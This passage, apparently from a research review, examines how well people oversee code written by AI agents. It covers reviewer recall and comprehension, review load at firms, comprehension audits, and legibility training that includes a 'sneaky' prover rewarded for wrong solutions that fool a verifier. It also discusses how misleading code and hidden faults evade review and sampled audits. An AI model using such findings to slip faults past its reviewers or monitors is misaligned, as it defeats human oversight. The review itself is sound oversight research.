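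The later programs were also less readable. The wrong ones had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity than the earlier wrong ones. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one pair of wrong solutions, the earlier program kept its main check in a short separate function, where the students could easily find the error. The later one had many nested loops and conditions. It passed only 26.8% of the problem's full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but it passed every test the students wrote.

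Training changed both the programs' readability and their ability to pass simple tests, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the rise in errors. With only ten students, that rise was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The model was also small and is now very old. When Wen and colleagues rewarded it for passing all of a problem's tests instead, its wrong programs misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak tests were a large part of the problem.

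*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues that varied complexity and asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. Greater complexity made them more likely to accept an incorrect revision, while labelling the revision as written by a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect. This is good evidence that the form of code affects which faults reviewers miss. But complex code isn't always longer, and deciding whether to accept one revision is easier than finding an unknown number of faults in a large diff.

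Smaller studies in the same summary did find effects from labels. Huang and colleagues tested 37 students, who were slightly less likely to accept a pull request labelled as machine-written. Tang and colleagues tested 28, who checked some code more carefully and performed better when they knew a language model had written it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-authored pull requests. While still uncertain about a change, 43.9% would block approval if it was AI-authored, compared with 19.4% if a human wrote it. These answers are self-reports, and nobody compared them with the faults the same people catch.

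Presentation can also affect whether programmers accept code. In an online experiment with 173 programmers, Li, Treude and Turel (2025, *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*) found that comments in AI-generated code affected how much of it participants adopted, whatever their expertise. A programmer's willingness to use code is therefore a poor substitute for a count of the faults found in it.

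AI reviewers also cannot stand in for people in these comparisons. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) tested seven language models and found that they detected security defects better in files with fewer tokens. But it compared different files rather than long and short versions of the same code, and the defects in the shorter files may have been more obvious. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, did better on more complex code for every kind of defect except those involving memory, whereas Singh and colleagues found that people did worse on more complex code.

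### What people understand of code an agent wrote

Studies of comprehension offer indirect evidence, since people who don't understand a program will struggle to find its subtler faults. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a game like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited the code directly. The others had a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

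The students had 50 minutes and didn't know that questions would follow. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Each student then answered up to 12 questions about their own program, without seeing it except for the snippets in the questions:

| Question | Correct with the agent | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements occur in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
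| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Across the four question types, the agent's users averaged about 67% and the chatbot's users about 84%. The agent's users did little better than chance at recognising their own code, but a reviewer has the code on screen and doesn't need to remember it. Predicting the effect of a change is closer to what a reviewer does, and the two groups scored almost the same on that, though Balepur and colleagues suspect those questions were too easy. The gap in explaining what a snippet is for is more worrying for oversight.

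In a final task, everyone had 20 minutes to extend their own program with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users scored 3.8 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.3 points lower to 23.9 points higher. A statistical breakdown suggests that the agent's users gained about 18 points from starting with a more complete program but lost about 20 from weaker comprehension, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers didn't assign comprehension at random, so the breakdown is less reliable than the comparison between the groups.

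Code size may have played a part. After the first task, the main game file averaged 125 lines for the agent's users and 83 for the chatbot's, partly because the agent's users had completed more of the game. Among the 27 students with the agent, those with fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood their code better. But the study didn't control the length of the code, and a student who understood the task well may have asked for less of it. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 77.7% on the questions, compared with 61.5% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt, but the first group also had somewhat more background knowledge.

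Balepur and colleagues measured students' comprehension after they had built something with an agent, but did not ask them to find a planted fault. The results may not apply to experienced developers reviewing a colleague's pull request, because they have more practice reading unfamiliar code.

### Comprehension audits

AI companies could test whether their own staff understand AI-written code. Some researchers at these companies have largely stopped reading code. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors regularly question the people responsible for AI-written research and development, and that the company pause the work if those people can't explain it.

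The auditors would need long-term access to the company's code, documents and planning. They would choose a contribution, meaning a piece of work for which a person or team is accountable, such as a change to how the company trains its models. It might include hundreds of commits across many pull requests. The auditors would study it first and tell the team only when ready to schedule the meeting, which would happen too soon afterwards for anyone to cram.

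The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The team would explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. At least one responsible person would have to answer adequately for each important aspect. The standard would be strictest for the design, the behaviour of the code and the process behind it. Nobody would have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

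The auditors would assess how well the team understood the work when it approved it, and give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team had fixed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, a unit could lose its authority to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. The proposal protects individuals from discipline, partly to give them less reason to bluff.

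Auditors would look at only a sample of the work. If teams would fail on a share f of contributions and the auditors choose n at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. If f is 5%, 17 audits give a 58% chance, and the auditors would need 90 to reach 99%. This assumes that they recognise every team that lacks understanding. If they recognised only half of those teams, 17 audits would have a 90% chance of detecting a failure when f is 25%.

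An audit can't show that the code is correct. A team could explain its shipping rules flawlessly without having noticed what the voucher file does to the total. A pass also doesn't show how many faults the team would find in an hour, and it covers only what the auditors ask about. Since different people can answer questions about different parts, a team could pass even if no one understood how the parts interact, unless the auditors asked about that.

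No AI company has piloted these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading standards as immature. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access would have a reason to pass it. Few people have enough expertise to question a leading laboratory's researchers about their own work. Bodkin and colleagues predict that the prospect of an audit would itself make staff pay more attention.

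Another proposal, from Chan and colleagues, comes closer to measuring recall. In "oversight red-teaming", a company would direct an AI system to subvert the company's research and see whether its normal oversight caught the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the proposal concentrates on automated oversight. If the company also counted what its human reviewers caught, and what they flagged in untouched work, it could estimate both recall and false alarms under realistic conditions.

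## How much code people can review

A reviewer who needs an hour to find a fault may have only ten minutes to review the change. The number of faults that reviewers miss therefore also depends on how much time they spend on review and how much code they have to review in that time.

### Limits before coding agents

Much of the usual advice about how large a code change should be comes from a 2006 study by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. The study covered about 2,500 reviews by some 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. Reviewers reported fewer defects per thousand lines when a change was long or when they reviewed it quickly. SmartBear therefore advised reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a sitting, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour.

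These limits are a rule of thumb. Nobody knew how many defects each change contained, so the study could count the defects reviewers reported but not the ones they missed. Long changes may also have fewer defects per line, for example because they contain a lot of mechanical renaming. The developers used SmartBear's own software, which gave the company a reason to present code review favorably.

Changes at Google were usually far smaller than this. In the company's 2018 study of about nine million of its own reviewed changes, the median change modified 24 lines, and the median developer spent 2.6 hours a week on review. Open-source developers reported an average of 6.4 hours a week in a 2013 survey cited by *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025).

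Figures for other groups of developers are similar. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over code review, estimates that it takes 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of research software engineers spent up to five hours a week on review, and 29% reviewed large or very large changes. The groups differ too much to show a trend, but review takes up a small part of the week in all of them.

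There is less evidence on whether people find more faults in smaller changes. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that small changes get through review faster, but faster reviews aren't necessarily better. In a controlled experiment from 2019, di Biase and colleagues had 28 developers review either one large change or the same change split into several coherent parts. Splitting the change reduced false alarms but had no detectable effect on the number of defects found. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both groups also had the same amount of code to read, so the experiment didn't test whether writing less code would help.

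### Review at firms that adopt agents

The largest study of review since agents spread is by two Harvard economists. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms. The November version has data up to August 2026 on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its estimates of what happens after a firm adopts coding agents:

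| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use a difference-in-differences design to compare firms that had adopted them with firms that hadn't yet. Suppose approval takes an average of 10 hours at each of two firms. A year later, it takes 17 hours at the firm that adopted agents and 12 at the firm that didn't. Something other than agents presumably added the 2 hours at the second firm, so Chen and Stratton would subtract 2 from the first firm's 7-hour increase and attribute the remaining 5 hours to adoption.

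The comparison assumes that the two firms would otherwise have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because much of the timing of adoption depends on how long each firm takes over security checks, legal approval and pilots. But a firm might also reorganise its teams or tighten its rules when it brings in agents. One engineer told them that their company began to require senior approval for all AI-generated code after outages. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article on the August version, notes that such rules could explain part of the effect. The delay would still result from adopting agents, but it would come from waiting for a senior engineer rather than from code that takes longer to read.

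At these firms, the review queue seems to come mainly from having more pull requests, each needing more correction, rather than from longer ones. If lines of code rise by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request grows by only about 6%. According to Pipeline Mag, the August version found no change in the size of pull requests, but the number of changes reviewers requested per pull request nearly doubled. Shorter code would help only if it also needed less correction or took less time to read.

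Extra reviewers are also hard to find at short notice. People already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews. One junior engineer's project had a single senior engineer who could approve changes and who looked at the junior's work about once a week. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, humans still did most of the reviewing.

Woodruff had expected reviewers to approve code with little scrutiny, but concludes from these figures that most firms put more effort into review instead. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which fits that interpretation. But as Woodruff notes, a firm that pays for engineering analytics is probably more disciplined than most, and bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures.

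Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that large gains in coding led to much smaller gains in released software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of 0 would mean that neither could replace any of the other, and higher values mean that replacement is easier. In a standard economic model with this elasticity and equal weights for the two inputs, output is

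Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work done by AI and H is human effort. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited A raises it by only 26%, because people still have to do their part. The equal weights are only an illustration, and human effort here includes much more than review.

### Company figures without a comparison group

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in a year, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. Together, these increases imply about 3.1 times as many lines per developer per month, if both figures cover the same diffs. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

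Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents, but it had no comparison group, so its figures can't show what would have happened without the agents. The figures do show that changes can grow quickly in size as well as in number. In the Harvard data, by contrast, the average pull request hardly grew.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company before and after each started using AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising with use, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones. The load on each reviewer doubled, and within months automated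 review covered more pull requests than human review did.

Comparing developers with their earlier selves rules out the possibility that AI users were simply more productive to begin with. But it doesn't fully separate the effect of the AI tools from the effect of the pull request target, because engineers who know that management is counting pull requests have a reason to submit more of them, with or without AI.

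### What reviewers at Microsoft report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 developers there between July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

Of respondents who had worked before AI-assisted authoring, 56% said keeping up with review had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Oversized changes were the most common complaint. Pull requests were too large at least half the time for 47% of respondents, and 60% said this happened more often than before, while 13% said less often. Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

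Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used or encountered AI in review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, most likely because people with long review queues turn to AI for help. One interviewee had built a review agent because reviewing could otherwise have taken eight hours a day. Only 1% of respondents had no experience with AI review, so there was almost no comparison group.

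Still, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Both results could be true if AI saves some time on each pull request while the number and size of pull requests grow faster. All of these results are self-reported, though, and only about 9% of those invited gave usable answers. Reviewers who were struggling may have been more willing to respond.

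Some of the extra work comes from authors who no longer know their own code. Of the respondents, 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said this happened less often. When an author can't say why the code has an extra check, the reviewer has to work out whether anyone wanted it. Interviewees used to read less closely when an experienced colleague had written the code. One now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's, because even an experienced colleague may not have read the code they submit.

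### Losing a stronger model for 19 days

If review limits how much software people finish, a better coding model should make little difference to the total. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tested the effect of a better model using a temporary loss of access to Claude Fable 5. A US export control directive cut off all customers on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, and access returned on July 1. Most of the model's users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

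Hua tracked public GitHub pull requests by 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Fable 5 appeared in 82.3% of the first group's pull requests before the suspension, 0.9% during it and 26.9% afterwards. The government chose the dates, so the reason developers switched models can't have been that their work had become easier or harder.

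The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available than during the suspension, after adjusting for the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the data are consistent with a small benefit or none. Hua also found that the merge rate fell by 0.9 points across five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, involving 1,208 developers, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2.

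Hardly any of this code had a second human reviewer, so human reviewers probably weren't holding the better code back. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median pull request was open for less than half an hour.

The merge rate also had little room to rise, since the Fable 5 users had merged 92.7% of their pull requests before the model came out. Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already handle. These developers may therefore be limited by how many tasks they are willing to hand over, or by how much time they have to describe and check them, though the experiment doesn't measure either.

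Hua's sample also can't show whether Fable 5 wrote better code, because a merge by the author means only that the author accepted it. The Harvard data are better evidence of a review bottleneck because they cover firms where other people normally have to approve the code. Hua's sample suggests a more basic oversight problem, which is that nobody but the author looks at what the agent wrote on many public projects.

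### When reviewers cannot read everything

Reviewers with too much code have to skip some of it, read it faster or rely on something other than reading. GitHub records suggest that they are doing at least some of this. Bodkin and colleagues examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. The share of non-AI pull requests that people reviewed held steady at around 80%, but the number of human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI and non-AI code. Reviewers may have paid less attention, or automated tools may have already caught the small problems.

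*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total. As they gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Pull requests waited 3.5 times as long for review. The median pull request did not get smaller, and the approval rate for human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period.

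The paper interprets this as habituation, in which reviewers get used to approving. The reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually fine, or they may have become better at telling agents what they wanted. Nobody knows how many faults these pull requests contained, so we can't tell from the data whether reviewers were careless or had good reason to trust the code.

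Agents may not be the direct cause either. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in projects that had adopted agents with 228 in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Awan concludes that wider changes in software development explain the decline better than agents do. But those changes could include AI, since developers in projects without agents may still use chatbots or AI reviewers.

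In the Harvard study, by contrast, reviewers wrote more comments after firms adopted agents. Both findings could be right because the settings differ. Firms can move paid staff from coding to review, and the Harvard estimates suggest that they did, but open-source projects often rely on volunteers and can't require them to work more hours.

#### Relying on test results

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they oversee agents. The developers did much of this oversight before there was finished code to review, by setting limits on what the agent could do, planning the work with it and watching it as it ran. They found agent-written code difficult to check, and some treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that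 developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

Reviewers understandably rely on tests, but review then no longer adds a separate check. Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious fault, and the tests catch 80 of the faults. A reviewer who reads the other 20 changes and catches 60% of their faults leaves 8, while one who approves everything that passes the tests leaves all 20. In both cases, the project's records would show a passing test run and a human approval for every merged change.

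Relying on passing tests is riskier if the agent also wrote them. An agent that misunderstood the shop's voucher rule would probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, so the test would pass and reassure the reviewer. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the students who judged misleading programs made a similar mistake with tests they had written themselves. The 17 interviews are too few to show how common it is to rely on passing tests, but the interviewees were heavy users at well-resourced organisations, who should know the limits of tests better than most.

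#### Choosing what to read

Reviewers can also concentrate on the parts that matter most. At Microsoft, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This shift makes sense if tools reliably catch low-level faults, but some code with serious faults looks right at a high level. One interviewee described how a team merged an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem, and only then noticed that it would have caused a fault in how nearly everyone views their email.

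AI can help people choose what to look at. Of the Microsoft respondents who used AI in review, 79% used it to understand a pull request and guide their reading, 25% to decide which changes within a pull request to look at first, and 13% to decide which pull requests to look at first. Reviewers who use AI in these ways depend on it to identify what is important.

Meta uses a system called RADAR to choose which diffs can skip human review. RADAR gives each diff a risk score based on how likely it is to cause an incident in the live product. Low-risk diffs go through further automatic checks, including an AI reviewer, and those that pass can be merged without a human reading them first. To illustrate the score's accuracy, Adams and colleagues say that it could catch 60% of the diffs that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all diffs. If 10 of 1,000 diffs would cause incidents, the 100 flagged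 diffs would contain 6 of them and the other 900 would contain 4. If all diffs took equally long to read, reviewers would then come across 13.5 times as many dangerous changes per hour in the flagged diffs as in the others.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 diffs. Developers reverted these diffs a third as often as others, and the diffs caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR selects the safest changes and leaves the risky ones to people, so these rates don't show that automated review is better than human review. They do suggest that the selection works for ordinary accidental faults. Faults that an agent had deliberately hidden in harmless-looking changes would be harder to screen out.

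### How much of the code gets read

A simple formula shows how these quantities fit together. Coverage is the share of new code that reviewers have time to read:

C = H × r / L

where H is the number of reviewer hours, r is the number of lines read per hour and L is the number of lines produced in the same period. A result above 1 means there is time to spare.

A developer who reviews for 8 hours a week, the middle of the Microsoft range, at 400 lines an hour, which is within SmartBear's recommended limit, can read 3,200 lines a week. The leading agent in the NetHack contest wrote about 3,500 lines on an active day, or 17,500 in a week with five such days. The developer could read about 18% of that code. Reading all of it would take nearly 44 hours, so one agent would need a full-time reviewer.

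Halving the length of every change reduces the total to 8,750 lines and raises coverage to about 37%. Doubling the review time to 16 hours raises coverage by the same amount, but it takes another day of someone's time every week. Shorter changes take no extra review time if the agent can write them without losing accuracy. Doing both would bring coverage to about 73%.

By this formula, if Meta's reviewers had kept the same hours and reading speed while lines per developer rose to 3.1 times their previous level, coverage would have fallen by about two-thirds. At the firms in the Harvard study, lines of code rose by 44% and labour spent on review by 43.4%, so coverage would have stayed almost unchanged at the same reading speed. This fits Woodruff's view that review at those firms was under strain but still working.

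Splitting a pull request doesn't reduce L, because two pull requests of 200 lines contain as much code as one of 400. The usual advice to keep changes small therefore doesn't raise coverage. To raise it, the agent has to solve the task with less code. For most current models, removing unneeded code wouldn't reduce L enough, since Goel and colleagues found that typically only about a tenth of the code blocks agents wrote for bug fixes were unneeded. Programs that agents have extended many times contain more code that could be removed. In SlopCodeBench, about half the lines in Kimi K2.6's programs were redundant.

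High coverage isn't enough either, because a reviewer can increase it by skimming. At 1,600 lines an hour, the reviewer would cover about 73% of the agent's 17,500 lines in the same 8 hours. The share of all faults they find is coverage times recall, where recall is the share they find of the faults in the code they read. If recall is 60% at the careful speed and 15% at the higher speed, the reviewer finds about 11% of all faults either way, despite covering four times as many lines at the higher speed.

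The comparison between shorter code and longer review assumes that reviewers read shorter code at least as fast per line, which may be false. If they still read 400 lines an hour, halving the code doubles coverage from 18% to 37%. If they slow down, coverage falls in proportion, to 27% at 300 lines an hour and 18% at 200, which is no better than with the original code.

The value of k depends on how the agent shortens the code. Replacing the shop's five-line charging rule with a single dense expression could easily make k less than one-fifth, which would leave the reviewer worse off. Deleting copied code is safer, but it would probably still lower k somewhat, because people skim copies faster than they read new logic. Removing a loyalty scheme that nobody requested might leave k close to 1, because the reviewer would have had to read that code as carefully as the rest. An experiment with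 long and short versions of the same program could measure both k and recall.

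## Training models to produce work that is easy to check

The way code is written affects how fast people can read it and how many of its faults they find, so AI companies could train models to write code that is easier to check. The best-known method comes from research on school mathematics that aimed for legibility, meaning how easily someone can check a model's output.

### Prover-verifier games

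Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not train it to keep its working clear. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* by adding a second, much weaker model to check the working.

The larger model, called the prover, writes a step-by-step solution. The smaller one, the verifier, reads it and scores how likely it is to be correct. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers, so a program could mark every solution. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45.

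A verifier that accepted everything would be useless, so the prover also has to try to fool it. The prover's instructions randomly assign it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution z to a problem x. Ideally, the game ends with two properties, though real models can only approximate them. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and always scores 1. Soundness means that any wrong solution, from any prover of the same kind, scores 0.

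Training runs in rounds, each with two phases. In the verifier phase, the researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong, and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher. In the prover phase, they keep the verifier fixed and train the prover by reinforcement learning. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the training program subtracts the batch's average score from the score of each solution. If the result is d, the reward is:

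| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, d above 0 | d | −d |
| Wrong, d above 0 | −d | d |
| Correct or wrong, d at or below 0 | −1 | −1 |

The new solutions then join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original weights. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round will usually fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows how the errors changed. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 9 × 5 is 36. By the third, its arithmetic was right, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, so it got 15 for Shawna's age and 75 for her father's.

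These rules sometimes favour wrong answers even in the helpful role. A correct solution with a below-average score gets −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.2 above average gets −0.2. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. With that reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles that a very small model could tell apart. The verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics, which is probably why it didn't steadily become harder to fool.

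The verifier also has to be the right size. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, confused solutions. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

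### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors to test whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and didn't learn whether they had judged correctly. They made 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions.

Training for correctness alone made the model accurate but its solutions hard to judge. The solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones. Once the helpful prover had been trained with the game, the contractors judged its solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and it solved more problems than the starting model.

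However, the game produced only about half the accuracy gain that training for correctness did, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for training for correctness, a tax of 20 percentage points. If the game achieved exactly half the gain, the starting model's accuracy must have been about 40%.

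The most useful result for oversight is that people found the solutions easier to check even though no person had scored them in training. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

Kirchner and colleagues didn't test the method on code, but they list doing so as future work. Their paper uses code only as an illustration, describing a sorting program that is hard to check because its author sacrificed clarity for conciseness or speed. In the mathematics experiment, the unintelligible solutions were long. Rewarding shorter output might have helped there, but it would make the sorting program even harder to check.

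To use the game on code, researchers would have to replace the known answers with tests, which faulty programs can pass. The tangled shipping function passes all three of the shop's tests, so the training program would label it correct and teach the verifier to accept it.

A small model may also be a poor substitute for human code reviewers, because complexity that misleads people doesn't necessarily mislead a model. A prover that learned to satisfy such a verifier might write code that people find harder to check.

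### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

In the original game, the verifier reads the prover's working as the solution, so a model that needs messy working to reach an answer loses accuracy when it has to be clear. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn the messy working into a clear solution. Kim and Lee tested this in February 2026.

The first model, the solver, learned only to get the right answer and was then left unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator took a fixed penalty if it changed the solver's final answer, even a wrong one. If the answer was right, the translator earned more for a more convincing rewrite. If it was wrong, a rewrite that scored above average lost reward in proportion to its score. In its sneaky role, the translator saw the correct answer and had to argue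 convincingly for a different one.

The solver and translator were both versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the verifier had 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, their accuracy was:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

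The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the tax almost disappeared. Some of the gap between 56.9% and 22.3% may exist because the prover in the ordinary game couldn't reason before writing its solution. The rewritten solutions were shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people judge them more accurately.

The faithful translator can change every step of the working as long as it reaches the same final number. To rewrite code, it would have to preserve the program's behaviour on every input and change only its form.

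A computer could fully compare the two versions of the shop's shipping function by running both on all 10,000 possible orders. If the translator turned the tangled function into the plain one, the check would find 9,000 differences, one for each order from 1,000 to 9,999. For larger programs, the computer could test only a sample of the possible inputs. If two versions differ on one input in 10,000, a thousand random comparisons will miss the difference about 90% of the time.

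The risk from a bad rewrite depends on which version runs. If developers merge the rewritten program, a bad rewrite can introduce bugs, but reviewers see the code that will run. If they keep the original, perhaps because it is faster, and use the rewrite only as an explanation, a reviewer could approve a clean program while a faulty one runs. Merging the rewrite and rerunning the tests on it is safer.

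### Rewards for smaller edits

Several groups have tried simpler rewards on code itself. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using tests as the main reward for fixing issues when tests are available, and adding other signals only as supplements. Edit size is a natural supplement because a program can measure it.

Zhu and colleagues, whose planted bugs have known minimal repairs, also trained a model to make smaller repairs. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs each. The model attempted each repair 16 times. A failed repair earned −0.2. A repair M that passed the tests earned

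r(M) = 0.1 − e(M)

where e(M) is the excess edit, meaning the share of the function that the repair changed beyond the share that the minimal repair would change. A perfect minimal repair earns 0.1, and one with an excess of 0.2 earns −0.1. A repair that passes the tests but has an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failed one.

The model can still learn from this reward when every attempt passes the tests, which it can't do with a reward based only on tests. If half the attempts are minimal repairs and half have an excess of 0.2, the average reward is 0, and training shifts the model from the larger repairs toward the minimal ones.

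Zhu and colleagues then tested the model on kinds of bug it hadn't seen in training:

| Training method | Bugs fixed | Average excess edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 78.2% | 0.050 |
| Imitation of minimal repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 |

The reward for small edits cut the excess by almost three-quarters and didn't reduce correctness. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, only moved from 32.6% to 33.2%. Training the model to imitate examples worked much less well. The model trained this way fixed 93.2% of bugs of the kinds it had practised on but fewer than half of the bugs of new kinds, and its LiveCodeBench score fell to 17.7%.

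There is also some evidence that people prefer the smaller repairs. Three developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs for ease of review. When they reached a decision, they chose the repair with the smaller excess 94.8% of the time. However, they judged only how easy the repairs looked to review and didn't have to find a fault.

Planted bugs suit this reward unusually well because undoing the planted change is both the smallest repair and the correct one. Even when the reward depended only on edit size and not on the tests, the trained model fixed 77.5% of the bugs. On real Java bugs confined to one function, a larger model trained in the same way changed an average of 34.5 tokens (names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks), down from 40.3. It fixed 14.5% of these bugs, compared with 14.9% before the training.

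For new features, a model needs to change more, and a penalty on size can discourage necessary work. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained Olmo3 7B, another small open model, to edit functions that another model had written. They had found that models often change more than they need to in code that isn't their own. They took the tasks from real pull requests in the programming language Rust and multiplied two scores to get the reward:

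R = S × E

E measures success. It gives 0.2 if the program builds, up to 0.4 for tests that already passed and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour. S measures how small the edit is:

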